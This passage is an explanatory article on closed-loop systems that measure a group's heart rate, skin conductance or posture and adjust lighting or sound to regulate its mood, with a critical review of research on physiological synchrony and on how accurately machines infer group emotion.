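# Closed-loop AI systems that regulate emotion and physiology in groups

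## What is a closed-loop system that regulates a group's emotions?

A closed-loop system that regulates a group's emotions measures the bodies or behaviour of several people, estimates how the group feels, changes something around them to shift that feeling, and measures again to set its next change. The part that acts on people, such as a lamp, loudspeaker, display, robot or message, is called the actuator. These systems combine control engineering, which is used in thermostats and autopilots, with affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. Engineers first built such loops for individuals. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures* traces one early example to NASA in the 1990s, where a computer analysed an operator's brain waves during simulated flying tasks and switched off parts of the automation so that the operator had to stay engaged.

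### One cycle in a meeting room

In a hypothetical case, five colleagues sit around a table for an hour, each with a wristband that records heartbeats and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. A computer controls the ceiling lamps. Someone has set it to keep the group moderately alert, at 0.4 on a scale where 0 is close to sleep and 1 is extreme agitation.

Twenty minutes into the meeting, the talk turns to the budget. The software compares the last thirty seconds of readings from each wristband with the same person's readings from the start of the meeting, and computes five scores: 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. It uses their mean, 0.6, as the estimate for the group, which is 0.2 above the target. The software dims the lamps by ten percentage points for every 0.1 above the target, so it dims them by twenty. Two minutes later, the scores are 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.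 The mean is now 0.5, so the software dims the lamps by another ten points.

*Artificial Intelligence for Emotion Regulation at Work* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of processing into sensing, mapping signals to a feeling, and acting. The sequence becomes a loop when the system also compares the feeling with a target and returns to sensing after it acts.

Even with clean, invented numbers, it is hard to know what happened in the room. The colleagues may have calmed down because they had finished discussing the budget, not because of the lamps. Although the group's average moved towards the target, the fifth person, who was already drowsy at 0.2, moved away from it.

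### What the scores stand for

Affect is how a person feels at a given moment, and includes both emotions and moods. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* follows the psychologist James Russell in distinguishing the two. An emotion is about a particular event, person or situation and usually passes soon, while a mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. For example, a person may feel anger, an emotion, at a colleague's remark and then be in an irritable mood all afternoon. In *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition*, Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2019) instead reserve "affect" for a raw and very brief feeling, and they note that engineers often use "mood" and "emotion" interchangeably.

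Russell's scheme places feelings on two axes, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Elation and anger are both high in arousal, but elation is pleasant and anger is unpleasant, and the same difference separates calm from sadness at low arousal. The meeting-room scores measure only arousal, so a mean of 0.6 could come from five people quarrelling or from five people who have just had a good idea.

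No sensor measures either axis directly. The table sets out what the usual signals do measure.

| Signal | What it measures | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | From one beat to the next |
| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between beats, a rough sign of how the nervous system regulates the heart | Needs many beats, so tens of seconds to minutes |
| Electrodermal activity | Changes in skin conductance caused by sweating, a sign of arousal | Peaks come and go in seconds; the baseline drifts over minutes |
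| Breathing | Rate, depth and regularity of breaths | Several seconds per breath |
| EEG | Electrical activity of the brain, from electrodes on the scalp | Thousandths of a second |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen in the outer brain, by near-infrared light | Seconds, because blood flow lags behind nerve activity |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness and tone | Fractions of a second, while someone speaks |
| Face | Movements of the facial muscles | Fractions of a second |
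| Posture and movement | How people sit, lean, gesture and walk | Seconds to minutes |
| Text | Words that people type, or a transcript of speech | Only when someone writes or speaks |

One common measure of heart rate variability is the square root of the average squared difference between successive beat-to-beat intervals. For example, intervals of 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds differ by 50 and 40, which gives about 45 milliseconds. *Changes in heart rate variability and hemodynamics of adolescents* treats this measure as a robust index of the parasympathetic nerves, which slow the body down for rest. The opposing sympathetic nerves prepare the body for exertion and control sweating, which is why skin conductance tracks arousal.

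Skin conductance also varies with humidity, temperature and physical activity, according to Schmidt and colleagues, who found that individuals can respond very differently to the same stimulus. In the studies they drew on, anger mostly raised heart rate, skin conductance and breathing rate, but amusement and happiness had similar physical effects. Faces and voices reveal more about a feeling's valence, but people can fake their expressions. *GLSTNet*, a paper on recognizing emotion from EEG, lists intentional masking and cultural differences as weaknesses of these cues.

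A closed-loop system can correct only what it measures in time. Lee and colleagues report that voice-based software produces a result every 20 milliseconds, while software using body signals produces one every 10 to 30 seconds, a difference of at least 500 times. Mood does not change fifty times a second, so most of the voice readings add nothing to an estimate of it. Slow measurements, however, can come too late. In the protocol *TEMPO-taVNS*, researchers using fNIRS play a tone for 30 seconds and follow it with 30 seconds of silence to capture one blood response. A sharp exchange in a meeting can be over by then.

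### The loop in symbols, and the open loop

Call the true state of the group *x*. The sensors deliver signals, and from these the software computes an estimate, written *x̂*. The target is *r* and the action is *u*. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep Modulation*, a review of devices that stimulate people during sleep, give the standard form of a closed loop:

*u*(*t*) = *K*[*r*(*t*) − *y*(*t*)]

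Here *y* is the measured output and *K* is the rule that turns a gap into an action. We can't measure a feeling the way we measure temperature, so an emotional loop uses the estimate *x̂* in place of *y*. In the meeting room, the gap is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and *K* is 100 percentage points of brightness per unit of arousal, so *u* is −20 percentage points.

A second equation describes what the action does to people. Branco, Ehteshami and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Tracking and Regulation of Emotional Valence State From Facial Electromyogram Measurements*, model one person's valence from step *k* to the next as

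*x*(*k*+1) = *x*(*k*) + *s*(*k*) + *u*(*k*) + *ε*(*k*)

The new state is the old state plus the effects of the surroundings *s*, the action *u* and random noise *ε*. In the meeting, *s* includes the budget. When the state *x* falls, the cause may be *s* or *u*, and a single cycle isn't enough to separate their effects.

Branco and colleagues tested their controller entirely in simulation. They built virtual subjects from recordings of a cheek muscle in 32 people who had watched music videos, and the controller's output entered the model as a number. The controller steered the estimated valence to the desired level. This result supports only the loop's calculations, because the simulation assumed that an action of the right size exists, and finding one is the hard part with real people.

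An open-loop system leaves out the measurement. One example is a timer that plays calming music at ten every morning. Liu and colleagues give the example of pink noise played at a constant volume all night, regardless of the sleeper's brain activity. Open-loop and closed-loop systems may play the same music.

A system with sensors is closed-loop only if new readings keep adjusting its response. Suppose the wristbands trigger a ten-minute piece of music when the group's score passes 0.6, and the software then ignores their readings until the piece ends. Liu and colleagues class such a device as open-loop because the readings after the trigger change nothing. An office at MIT also had sensors without a closed loop. In *Mediated Atmospheres*, Zhao, Azaria and Paradiso fitted it with body sensors and controllable lighting, video projection and sound, and tested it with 29 people, but in that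 early form the readings did not control the room.

Complete closed loops are less common than use of the term suggests. Liu and colleagues cite a review of 148 studies on sleep and stimulation in which only 20 used closed-loop methods. Research on emotion also tends to test parts of the loop rather than the whole. For example, *The machine can say it but cannot hear it (2026)* used a modest sample of young adults to examine how messages evoke emotion and how the body expresses it, but did not test whether closing the loop maintains arousal.

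### Who acts on the estimate

The lamps in the meeting room follow a fixed rule. The same wristbands could instead feed a screen that shows the group's score and leaves the five colleagues to decide whether to take a break, change the subject or carry on. They then make the comparison and take the action themselves, and if they ignore the screen, there is no loop. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality (2026)*, a review of virtual and augmented reality systems that use body data, describes several displays of this sort. DYNECOM shows each user's EEG as an aura around their avatar and uses a bridge between two partners to show how far their breathing has synchronised. In a virtual concert, several people's EEG signals together generate the visual effects.

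A system with a fixed rule responds as its designer chose in advance, without a person deciding each time. If the rule is to dim the lights when the score is high, the system will keep dimming them even for a group that dim light makes restless. But anyone can read the rule and predict how the system will respond.

A learning system starts without that assumption. It might try dimmer lamps, then warmer ones, then quiet music, record how the scores change after each, and use more of whatever preceded an improvement. It needs an objective function, the quantity it is built to maximize or minimize, and a badly chosen one can do harm. It also needs trials, and in a meeting every trial affects the people present. The conversation changes during each trial too, which makes it harder to tell what effect the trial had.

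In *Real-time Work Environment Optimization using Multimodal Media and Body Sensor Network*, Zhao, Seitinger and colleagues (2021) built both of these automatic designs into the MIT office and tested them on nine people individually. In "Preset Mode" the room followed predefined rules, and in "Learning Mode" it adjusted to the user's responses. In Learning Mode, participants spent twice as long in a state of high stress recovery when the system optimised for recovery as when it optimised for focus. Both conditions used an adaptive room, so the result shows that the choice of objective mattered, but not that an adaptive room works better than an ordinary office.

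Closed-loop systems still rarely learn from experience. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) reviewed 27 systems that sense body signals and respond to them, mostly to manage attention or mental workload rather than emotion. The most common response, at 30%, was to show users their own brain signals. Only one system used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and reward, and its final decision still followed rules. All 27 systems reacted after a state had set in rather than anticipating it.

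### What a group adds

Most complete loops still have one person in them. *MindMelody (2026)*, for instance, uses a listener's EEG to steer the music that a computer generates for that listener. Extending the equation of Branco and colleagues to five people shows what changes:

*x*ᵢ(*k*+1) = *x*ᵢ(*k*) + *s*ᵢ(*k*) + *b*ᵢ*u*(*k*) + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ[*x*ⱼ(*k*) − *x*ᵢ(*k*)] + *ε*ᵢ(*k*)

Each person *i* now has their own state, and the software must reduce the five states to something it can compare with a target. The mean is the obvious choice, but it discards the differences between people. Five people at 0.6 have the same mean as the mixed group in the budget example.

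The action *u* has no subscript because everyone sits under the same lamps, and only the response *b*ᵢ differs from person to person. If dimming calms four people and makes the fifth drowsy, no single brightness suits them all. Headphones or private messages would let the system act on each person separately, but it would no longer be acting on the room they share.

The sum describes how people affect one another, and *a*ᵢⱼ is how strongly person *j* draws person *i* towards *j*'s state. For *Towards Smart Workplaces*, Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people from eight university workgroups straight after meetings. They distinguish group emotion, an immediate shared reaction to something, from group mood, a more lasting atmosphere that members shape together. Some participants said their moods gradually converged. One found it "really hard to differentiate my own mood from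 the group mood", which is a problem for any system that treats self-reports as accurate measures of individuals' moods.

Mutual influence can make a group easier to calm, but it can also make the system's effect harder to measure. If the lamps calm one dominant speaker, that speaker might calm the other four people at the table. Or the lamps might affect nobody while the speaker's own change of tone shifts all five scores, and the software would wrongly attribute the shift to the lamps. People's body signals may also begin to move together, though whether this reflects shared feeling is a separate question.

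Wu and colleagues did not test a closed-loop system, but their participants had experience with automation in shared rooms that was not designed to respond to mood. They complained that office curtains and lights adjusted themselves during meetings and left the room too bright or too dark. Colleagues with different preferences also came into conflict over them.

### A group platform on offer

Ohio State University is already offering a complete closed-loop system for licensing. The *Adaptive Multi-User Biofeedback Ambience Control Platform*, developed by an engineering professor at the university, takes body signals from one or more people, selects a response in line with "predefined or learned well-being objectives", adjusts the surroundings and refines the response through continuing feedback. It can follow fixed rules or learn, and can be controlled by one central unit or several units.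 The university proposes it for homes, workplaces, classrooms, simulators and clinical settings such as recovery rooms.

Ohio State's listing differs from MIT's offer mainly in its greater ambition. In MIT's *Interface for Control of Atmospheric Qualities for Indoor Environments*, one user sets a target state for one person, for example on axes of focus and restoration, and the software selects a scene close to that target on those axes. Ohio State's listing extends control to "collective needs" but doesn't explain how the platform would weigh the needs of one drowsy person against those of four agitated ones.

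Ohio State's licensing listing describes what the technology is meant to do but reports no trial and no measured change in anyone's mood, so it isn't evidence that the technology has an effect.

An installation could also run smoothly without regulating a group's emotions. *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback (2026)* examined individuals who performed a flying task with real feedback from their brain signals, sham feedback that did not reflect their current signals, or no feedback. Average arousal followed the same course in all three conditions. An earlier study by Faller and colleagues had found that people flew about seven seconds longer on the hard course with real feedback than with none. The newer paper attributes that gain to brief shifts in arousal at critical moments, such as the approach to a small ring, because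 the feedback had not changed the average level.

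## Do people's heart rates and other body signals synchronise, and what does that show?

When people talk, drum or sit through a lecture together, their heart rates and skin conductance often rise and fall together more than they would by chance. This is physiological synchrony, a statistical relation over time between the body signals of two or more people. *Interpersonal Autonomic Physiology* (2017), a systematic review, reports it in new and established relationships and across a range of settings. However, *Correlates of interpersonal physiological synchrony and sources of empirical heterogeneity* (2026), another review, calls its psychological meaning ambiguous "despite decades of work". Most of the research measures people without feeding anything back to them, so it is relevant to the sensing and estimating parts of a closed loop but doesn't test the part that acts on people.

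### From two heart rates to one score

Suppose two of the colleagues in the meeting room, Anna and Ben, wear wristbands that report heart rate every five seconds. Anna's eight readings are 70, 70, 74, 78, 74, 70, 70 and 70 beats per minute. Ben's are 60, 60, 60, 64, 68, 64, 60 and 60. Each has one small surge, and Ben's comes five seconds after Anna's.

The software computes the correlation between the two series, which runs from −1 (they move in opposite directions) to 1 (they move exactly together). Ben's lower resting rate makes no difference, because a correlation ignores each person's average. Simultaneous readings give a correlation of 0.5. The software then shifts one series against the other. When it pairs each of Anna's readings with Ben's next one, the correlation is 1. When it pairs each of Ben's with Anna's next one, the correlation is −0.35. In symbols,

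*r*(*τ*) = corr[*x*(*t*), *y*(*t* + *τ*)]

where *x* is Anna's heart rate, *y* is Ben's and *τ* is the lag. The synchrony score is the highest value across the lags, which in this case is 1. The peak lies at a lag of five seconds, so Anna leads. Leading means only that her heart changed first. If a door slams and her heart reacts faster than Ben's, she leads without having influenced him at all.

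People fall in and out of synchrony over an hour, so researchers cut a long recording into windows and compute a synchrony score for each. *Heart rate synchrony as a marker of real-world social engagement* (He, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) used five-minute windows laid end to end. *A Dynamic State‐Based Framework for Quantifying Triadic Autonomic Synchrony During Group Decision‐Making* (Gupta, Suttkus and colleagues, 2026) used 60-second windows, moved forward one second at a time. Short windows catch brief episodes, but they contain few heartbeats, so their scores are less steady than those from long windows. However, a system using end-to-end five-minute windows would get only twelve scores from an hour's meeting, which gives it little data to guide its adjustments.

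These choices can change the answer. He and colleagues correlate only simultaneous readings, so their method would give Anna and Ben 0.5 rather than 1. Gupta and colleagues, in one of their checks, try every lag up to 15 seconds in either direction and keep the best fit:

*L* = max *R*²(*τ*), for *τ* between −15 and 15 seconds

*R*² is the square of the correlation, which removes its sign, so two people whose signals move in opposite directions can score as high as two whose signals move together. Another common measure, the phase-locking value, is high when two rhythms keep a constant offset from each other. In *Rhythms of interaction*, a review of social coordination, Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues (2026) warn that readers need to know exactly which type of synchrony a paper refers to and on what timescale.

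### Groups of three or more

The simplest synchrony score for a group is the average of its pairs' scores, but this can hide subgroups. In a group of five, which has ten pairs, an average of 0.3 might mean that every pair correlates at 0.3, or that three people correlate perfectly with each other while the other two correlate with no one. Treating the group as a network, with each person as a node and each pair's score as the strength of their link, makes the subgroup of three visible.

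*Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony Predicts Group Cohesion* (Tomashin, Gordon and Wallot, 2022) uses multidimensional recurrence analysis, which analyses all group members at once. At each moment, the readings of three people form one point in a three-dimensional space. In the paper's toy example, the points at four successive moments are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (2, 3, 1) and (25, 40, 99). The first three lie within about 2.2 units of one another, and the last is more than 100 away. If any distance under 3 counts as a recurrence, the first three moments all match one another and each moment matches itself, giving 10 matches in a grid of 16, or 62.5%.

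The percentage shows how often the group returns to a similar joint state, and related measures show how long it stays there. Three people with steady heart rates would also return to the same state often, so a high percentage alone does not establish that they affect one another.

Gupta and colleagues use a third method. For each time window, they compute 78 features of each person's heart rate variability and skin conductance, then the differences between each pair of members. A clustering algorithm sorts the windows into five states, ordered by how alike the members' features are.

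### How much synchrony appears by chance

If Anna and Ben both arrive out of breath from the stairs and calm down over ten minutes, their heart rates will correlate strongly even if they sit in separate buildings. Trying many time lags and keeping the highest correlation raises the score further. Researchers therefore shuffle or re-pair the recordings to remove any real interaction, compute the same score on these surrogate data, and check whether real groups score higher.

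| How researchers make the surrogate data | What survives | What a higher score in real groups shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one person's readings in time | The range of values | Very little |
| Generate artificial signals as smooth as the real ones | The range of values and the smoothness | The timing of the real signals matches beyond chance |
| Pair recordings from different times | Each real signal | People have something in common at the same moment, either interaction or surroundings |
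| Pair people from different groups who had the same stimulus | Each real signal and the effect of the stimulus | Something beyond the stimulus, such as interaction |

Shuffling is too weak a test of synchrony because body signals are smooth. Heart rate rarely drops from 78 to 60 in a second, so neighbouring readings are similar, and an hour of data contains far fewer independent readings than it seems to. Large correlations often arise by chance between smooth signals but rarely between jagged ones. Shuffling makes a signal jagged, so almost any two real recordings will correlate more strongly than shuffled ones, even if the people were not synchronised. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping one member's signals and replacing the other two members' with artificial signals that have the same spread of values and the same mix of slow and fast changes.

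*Interpersonal physiological synchrony in piano ensemble performance* reports on 120 performances by 30 pairs of pianists. The heart rates of real partners had a mean synchrony score of 0.353, compared with 0.131 when the pianists were re-paired at random. More than a third of the real partners' score was therefore background, since it also appeared between people who had not been playing together.

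Re-pairing people from different groups isolates the effect of interaction only if every group experiences the same events at the same times, as when audiences hear a gunshot at the same point in a film. When groups discuss a problem, events such as jokes come at different times in each group, so swapping members between groups removes the shared events along with the interaction.

### Cohesion

Tomashin and colleagues analysed 261 people, mostly psychology students, in 87 groups of three. Every group first sat together quietly for five minutes. Then 45 groups drummed to a tempo from a loudspeaker, and the other 42 agreed on a ranking of 15 items by their usefulness after a plane crash. Afterwards, each person rated their group's cohesion by answering questions about teamwork and mutual reliance.

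During the tasks, the real groups scored higher on synchrony than groups the researchers had assembled from strangers' recordings (*p* = 0.033), but during the quiet period they did not. Synchrony during the task did not predict cohesion (*p* = 0.19), and synchrony during the quiet period went with lower cohesion. The researchers then subtracted the quiet-period score from the task score, and the difference did predict cohesion.

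The effect is small. The full model explains 7 to 8% of the variation in cohesion, and part of that comes from the type of task rather than synchrony. The researchers turned to the change score after the plain one failed, so the finding needs testing on new groups. An earlier analysis of the drumming experiment, using ordinary cross-correlation, found a link with cohesion without subtracting anything, so the choice of method evidently matters a good deal. The three-person score added nothing to the prediction once the model included each member's average over their pairs, which counts against the idea that a cohesive group behaves like a single organism.

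### Engagement

In a study outside the laboratory, He and colleagues followed 72 students on three four-day trips to New York, using heart rate wristbands, phones that recorded location, and hearing aids clipped to collars to measure the surrounding sound. When the groups were together, synchrony was 1.35 to 2.94 standard deviations higher than in recordings from mismatched times, depending on the trip. Results for individual pairs were weaker. On two trips, pairs were more synchronised within 20 metres of each other than more than a kilometre apart, by 0.57 and 0.79 standard deviations. On the other trip, the difference was not statistically significant.

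The paper's title calls heart rate synchrony a marker of social engagement, but the researchers inferred engagement from the kind of activity rather than measuring it directly. Synchrony exceeded the level in mismatched recordings by 2.33 standard deviations in one lecture, by 1.26 in a group game with intense discussion, and by a non-significant 0.36 at a rooftop reception where people stood scattered about. Guests at a reception can be thoroughly engaged with whoever is in front of them, but the group will still score low because they are in different conversations. The pattern fits shared attention at least as well as it fits engagement with other people.

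Synchrony was also lower in loud surroundings. However, loudness, clarity of sound and average heart rate together explained less than 3% of its variation.

### Performance

Does a synchronised group work better? In *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction* (Streuber, Rogula and colleagues, 2026), 23 groups of three students thought up uses for a brick and filled in missing letters in words. Some groups met face to face, some over Zoom and some as avatars in virtual reality.

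"Synchrony" here means that group members had similar levels of heart rate variability during the same few minutes. Two people can match on this measure while their hearts speed up and slow down at unrelated times. Groups that met in virtual reality or face to face were more synchronised than groups that met on Zoom. The type of meeting accounted for 12% or 20% of the variation in synchrony, depending on the measure of heart rate variability.

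The study made no comparison with surrogate data, and its analysis treated the 67 participants as independent, although members of the same group are not. It also averaged over the resting periods before and after the tasks. Every participant sat in a separate room during the first resting period, so the Zoom groups may have contained people who differed more to begin with. The study found no significant difference between virtual reality and face-to-face meetings, but with so few groups, this is not good evidence that the two are equivalent.

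Across all groups, those whose members had more similar heart rate variability tended to produce a wider range of ideas (correlations of 0.25 and 0.33). Within each type of meeting, the only significant correlations were with the number of ideas, and only in the face-to-face groups. Members' body signals were as similar in virtual reality as they were face to face, but the virtual reality groups came up with fewer ideas, an average of 24.4 compared with 27.7.

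Gupta and colleagues studied 12 groups of three who had to agree on a similar ranking of survival items. The groups spent 48% of the time in the state in which their signals were most alike. They typically stayed in it for 13 to 25 seconds at a time, compared with 4 to 8 seconds for the artificial signals. This is strong evidence of alignment beyond chance, but some of that alignment could come from members reacting to the same event, such as one of them raising their voice, which the artificial signals would not reflect. Time in this state was not reliably related to members' anxiety, but with 12 groups the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

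### Null results and small averages

Higher heart rate synchrony does not always mean that two people are working together better or enjoying the interaction more. In *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty*, Boukarras, Placidi and colleagues (2025) seated 40 pairs of strangers at a table and asked them to grasp two bottle-shaped objects at the same time. Heart rate synchrony was unrelated to how well they did this. It rose when the rules changed and the pairs had to learn a new version of the task, and they also rated the interaction worse at those times.

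In *How our hearts beat together* (2023), Flory, Guglielmini and colleagues had 20 pairs tap in time with each other. Boukarras and colleagues report that heart synchrony was higher during tapping than at rest, but no higher than in random pairings. The two experiments show that working closely together does not reliably bring synchrony above chance, and that synchrony does not reliably lead to better work. Neither repeated an earlier protocol exactly, so they are not strictly failed replications.

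The meta-analysis *Multimodal interpersonal synchrony* combined 13 samples totalling 369 people and found a weak correlation of 0.18 between synchrony of body signals and synchrony of behaviour, so either one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Tomashin and colleagues cite a more favourable meta-analysis, which found an overall positive effect of heartbeat synchrony on outcomes such as cohesion and performance.

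Psychotherapy research on synchronised behaviour, rather than heart rates, also shows more clearly that synchrony occurs than that it helps. *Facilitating dyadic synchrony in psychotherapy sessions* found that clients and their therapists were far more synchronised than randomly paired people. Across 17 studies, though, the association between synchrony and the results of therapy was "neutral to mildly positive".

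### Is synchrony a by-product?

People who listen to the same story alone still show synchronised heart rates, even though they cannot influence one another. This finding underlies the main objection to treating synchrony as a sign of connection, which is that two people's bodies will respond alike if they do or watch the same thing, and the correlation is a by-product.

Hamilton and colleagues distinguish true synchronisation from entrainment by mechanism. In true synchronisation, two rhythms adjust to each other, as when fireflies come to flash together. In entrainment, an outside signal such as a film drives both rhythms. The two mechanisms can produce the same statistics, and telling them apart usually takes computational modelling. In New York, He and colleagues could not separate the two, as they acknowledge.

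One reply is that a shared stimulus is not enough to synchronise people, because they also have to pay attention to it. He and colleagues note that distracted listeners synchronise less with other listeners. Synchrony would then still be useful for studying an audience, even if its members never interact. This is a good reply, but it means that synchrony measures attention rather than the bond between people.

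Another reply is that on all three New York trips, students who had known each other beforehand were more synchronised than strangers, although all of them were with the group at the time. The difference ranged from 0.17 on one trip to 0.95 on another, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that familiar pairs always scored higher. But friends also tend to sit side by side and join the same conversation, which could explain the difference. The location data cannot rule this out, because the researchers counted a group as together when its members were on average less than 100 metres apart.

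Hamilton and colleagues argue that if synchrony predicts a result that matters, such as learning, its cause may be unimportant for applied purposes. This reasoning works for a system that only observes, but not for a closed loop, where each adjustment is itself a stimulus shared by the group. Dimming the lamps in a meeting room might slow five people's hearts at once, and the software would then record a rise in synchrony that it had caused. Heart rate also varies with breathing, so a pulsing light that everyone breathes along with could align the heart rates of people who have no interest in one another. Similarly, when a robot leads a support group, every member hears the same words at the same moment.

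### Conflict, stress and closeness

Even if all synchrony came from real interaction, it would be a doubtful goal, because people also interact when they quarrel. *Physiological attunement and flourishing*, a review, describes a study by Coutinho and colleagues in which the skin conductance of 32 couples was more synchronised when they discussed negative topics than when they discussed positive ones. Boukarras and colleagues cite other work that links synchrony to negative feelings and to distress in couples. Findings on whether such physiological links help or harm partners are contradictory, according to *Do Parental Hormone Levels Synchronize During the Prenatal and Postpartum Periods?*.

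More synchrony is not always better between parents and infants either. Hamilton and colleagues describe a study where mothers with anxiety showed abnormally high touch synchrony with their babies, while mothers with depression showed abnormally low synchrony. They suggest that the best level may lie in the middle and that people need to move in and out of synchrony. They also cite evidence that close coordination can make it harder for people to regulate their own feelings.

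### Synchrony as a target

These findings make synchrony a poor objective function. A heated argument could score higher than a relaxed conversation, and so could a fire alarm, because it frightens everyone at once. Boukarras and colleagues found lower synchrony in pairs with more social anxiety, so a system that maximised synchrony might treat an anxious member as a problem to correct. Synchrony would work better as a supplementary measure. A lecturer might use it to see roughly when a class stops attending to the same thing, as long as another measure, such as the students' own ratings, shows how they feel about it.

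The case for targeting synchrony would be stronger if raising it made people feel closer, but correlations cannot establish that. *Social and nonsocial synchrony are interrelated and romantically attractive* reports that, before its own experiments, it was unknown whether synchrony leads to attraction or attraction leads to synchrony. In one of these experiments, 144 people watched videos of an actor and an actress whose synchrony was either high or low. This tests how a couple looks to others and provides little evidence about what the couple feels. Experiments that show people their own shared signals test more directly whether synchrony makes them feel closer.

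*Synchronous Smiles and Hearts* studied paired meditations and found that one exercise affected both closeness and heart rate synchrony. But synchrony did not predict how much closer the partners felt (a standardised effect of 0.03) or how much they shared in a money game. If the exercise brought people closer, it seems to have done so through something other than heart rate synchrony.

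## How accurately can a machine infer how a group feels?

Synchrony shows at most that people are responding together. To regulate a group's mood, a system also has to estimate what the people feel. It must first infer each person's affect from that person's signals, then infer the group's state from its members' affect.

Averaging estimates across a group can reduce the effect of individual errors. Suppose software estimates the arousal of five colleagues with a typical error of 0.2 for each. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error of the mean is 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. But if the room is hot and all five sweat more, the software will overestimate everyone's arousal, and averaging won't remove that shared error.

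Inferring a group's mood from its members' moods is difficult because the group's mood may not be the average of theirs. In *Towards GroupSense*, Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their own moods during a meeting and then agree on the group's mood. The agreed mood sometimes stayed the same while one or two members were visibly excited or disengaged.

Some software estimates the group's emotion more directly. In the EmotiW challenges of 2018 and 2020, research teams competed to do this from images or video. Bota, Zhang and colleagues report in *Group Synchrony for Emotion Recognition using Physiological Signals* that approaches combining individuals' emotions with the surrounding scene were generally more accurate.

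### Why arousal is easier to detect than valence

Skin conductance reveals arousal but not valence, because the nerves that make people sweat become active whether a person is about to flee or about to cheer. Heart rate does not separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones either. *A real-world dataset of group emotion experiences based on physiological data* (Bota, Brito and colleagues, 2024) summarises a review by the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig, which found that heart rate rises in both anger and happiness and falls in both contentment and some kinds of sadness.

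In tests of software, the gap between arousal and valence is smaller than this suggests. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 model designs on 19 datasets of skin conductance and pulse recordings. It scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the target cases and raises fewer false alarms. With skin conductance alone, the best F1 on each dataset averages about 0.70 for arousal and 0.66 for valence.

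Overlapping labels may explain why the scores are so close. Many experiments compare a stressful task, which is arousing and unpleasant, with rest or meditation, which is neither. In those experiments, a model that detects only arousal will also get valence right, but it will get valence wrong when people are excited about something good.

### What counts as the right answer

To measure accuracy, researchers need a "ground truth", a record of what people really felt. No instrument provides one, so researchers use people's own reports, the judgements of outside observers, or the emotion that a film or task was supposed to produce. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025), a survey, includes datasets based on self-reports and on observers' judgements. In one, 58 people assessed their own responses to videos, and in another, five outside annotators rated YouTube clips.

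Asking people how they feel during an event interrupts it, while asking them later relies on memory. Outside observers avoid both problems but see only what people show. Annotators also disagree. For *Emo-FilM*, 44 raters annotated emotion in 14 short films, and their mean agreement was only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect.

An accuracy figure therefore measures only how well software predicts the kind of label it was tested on. Software that matches outside annotators 90% of the time predicts their labels well, but it predicts feelings only as well as the annotators did. Singh and colleagues tested this difference by training models on labels that researchers had assigned according to the stimulus, such as "high arousal" for a stress test. These models reached an F1 of at most 0.63 when predicting what people said they felt, while models trained on expert annotations reached up to 0.76.

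It also matters whose feeling the label describes. *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (2025) separates the emotion people perceive in someone else's face from the emotion they feel while watching it. A model using EEG reached an F1 of 0.50 for felt arousal and 0.40 for perceived valence. Both scores are above the chance level of 0.33 but too low to guide a room's lighting reliably.

### Reading a meeting from its chairs

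GroupSense uses a less intrusive signal, the way people shift their weight in a chair. Wu and colleagues put four pressure sensors under the legs of each ordinary office chair and recorded 46 people in 14 university groups during their regular meetings, which lasted 26 to 49 minutes. Software used the four readings to calculate each person's centre of pressure, the point where their weight rests on average. "Posture activity" was how far this point moved from one second to the next, averaged over a minute.

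After the meeting, participants watched a video of it and marked at least ten moments when their mood changed. For each moment, they chose from cartoon characters representing nine moods, such as cheerful, irritated and calm, and rated how engaged they had been. The researchers converted the moods to valence and arousal and interpolated linearly between the marks. A participant who marked ten moments gave a report only every three to five minutes, so much of the minute-by-minute ground truth is interpolated.

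| Correlation of posture activity with | Individual reports | Group reports |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Engagement | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Valence | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Movement had statistically significant correlations with arousal and engagement, but not with valence. People moved more when they were cheerful or excited, but also when irritated. Even the strongest correlation, 0.37, leaves most of the variation in reported arousal unexplained. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people also move because they are tired or uncomfortable.

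The researchers also calculated "postural synchrony" from how widely the members' centres of pressure were spread at each moment:

*PS* = 1 / (1 + Var *x* + Var *y*)

Here *x* is each person's left–right position and *y* is their front–back position. If everyone's weight rests at the same point on the chair, both variances are 0 and the score is 1. Unlike the synchrony scores for heart rate, this score measures how similar people's positions are rather than a relation over time, so four people slumped in the same way would score 1 even without moving.

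Postural synchrony was higher when a group reported a shared mood than when it did not, except when engagement was high. In lively brainstorming, people coordinated through talk, laughter and eye contact while their bodies moved independently. The researchers counted every neutral mood as "not aligned", even if all the members felt neutral, so the difference may partly reflect whether the group had a noticeable mood.

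A closed loop that relied on posture could respond late, because reported mood usually changed before posture did. In one case the other members took about a minute to adopt similar postures. Facilitators and dominant speakers also tended not to match their listeners' postures, so a system that rewarded postural synchrony could classify good leadership as discord. The study looked for associations and did not test whether software could predict the mood of a new group. It also treated members of the same group as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

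### Using the rest of the group as evidence

Bota, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that does make predictions. It estimates one person's affect from the labels of the other members, giving more weight to members whose body signals are more synchronised with that person's:

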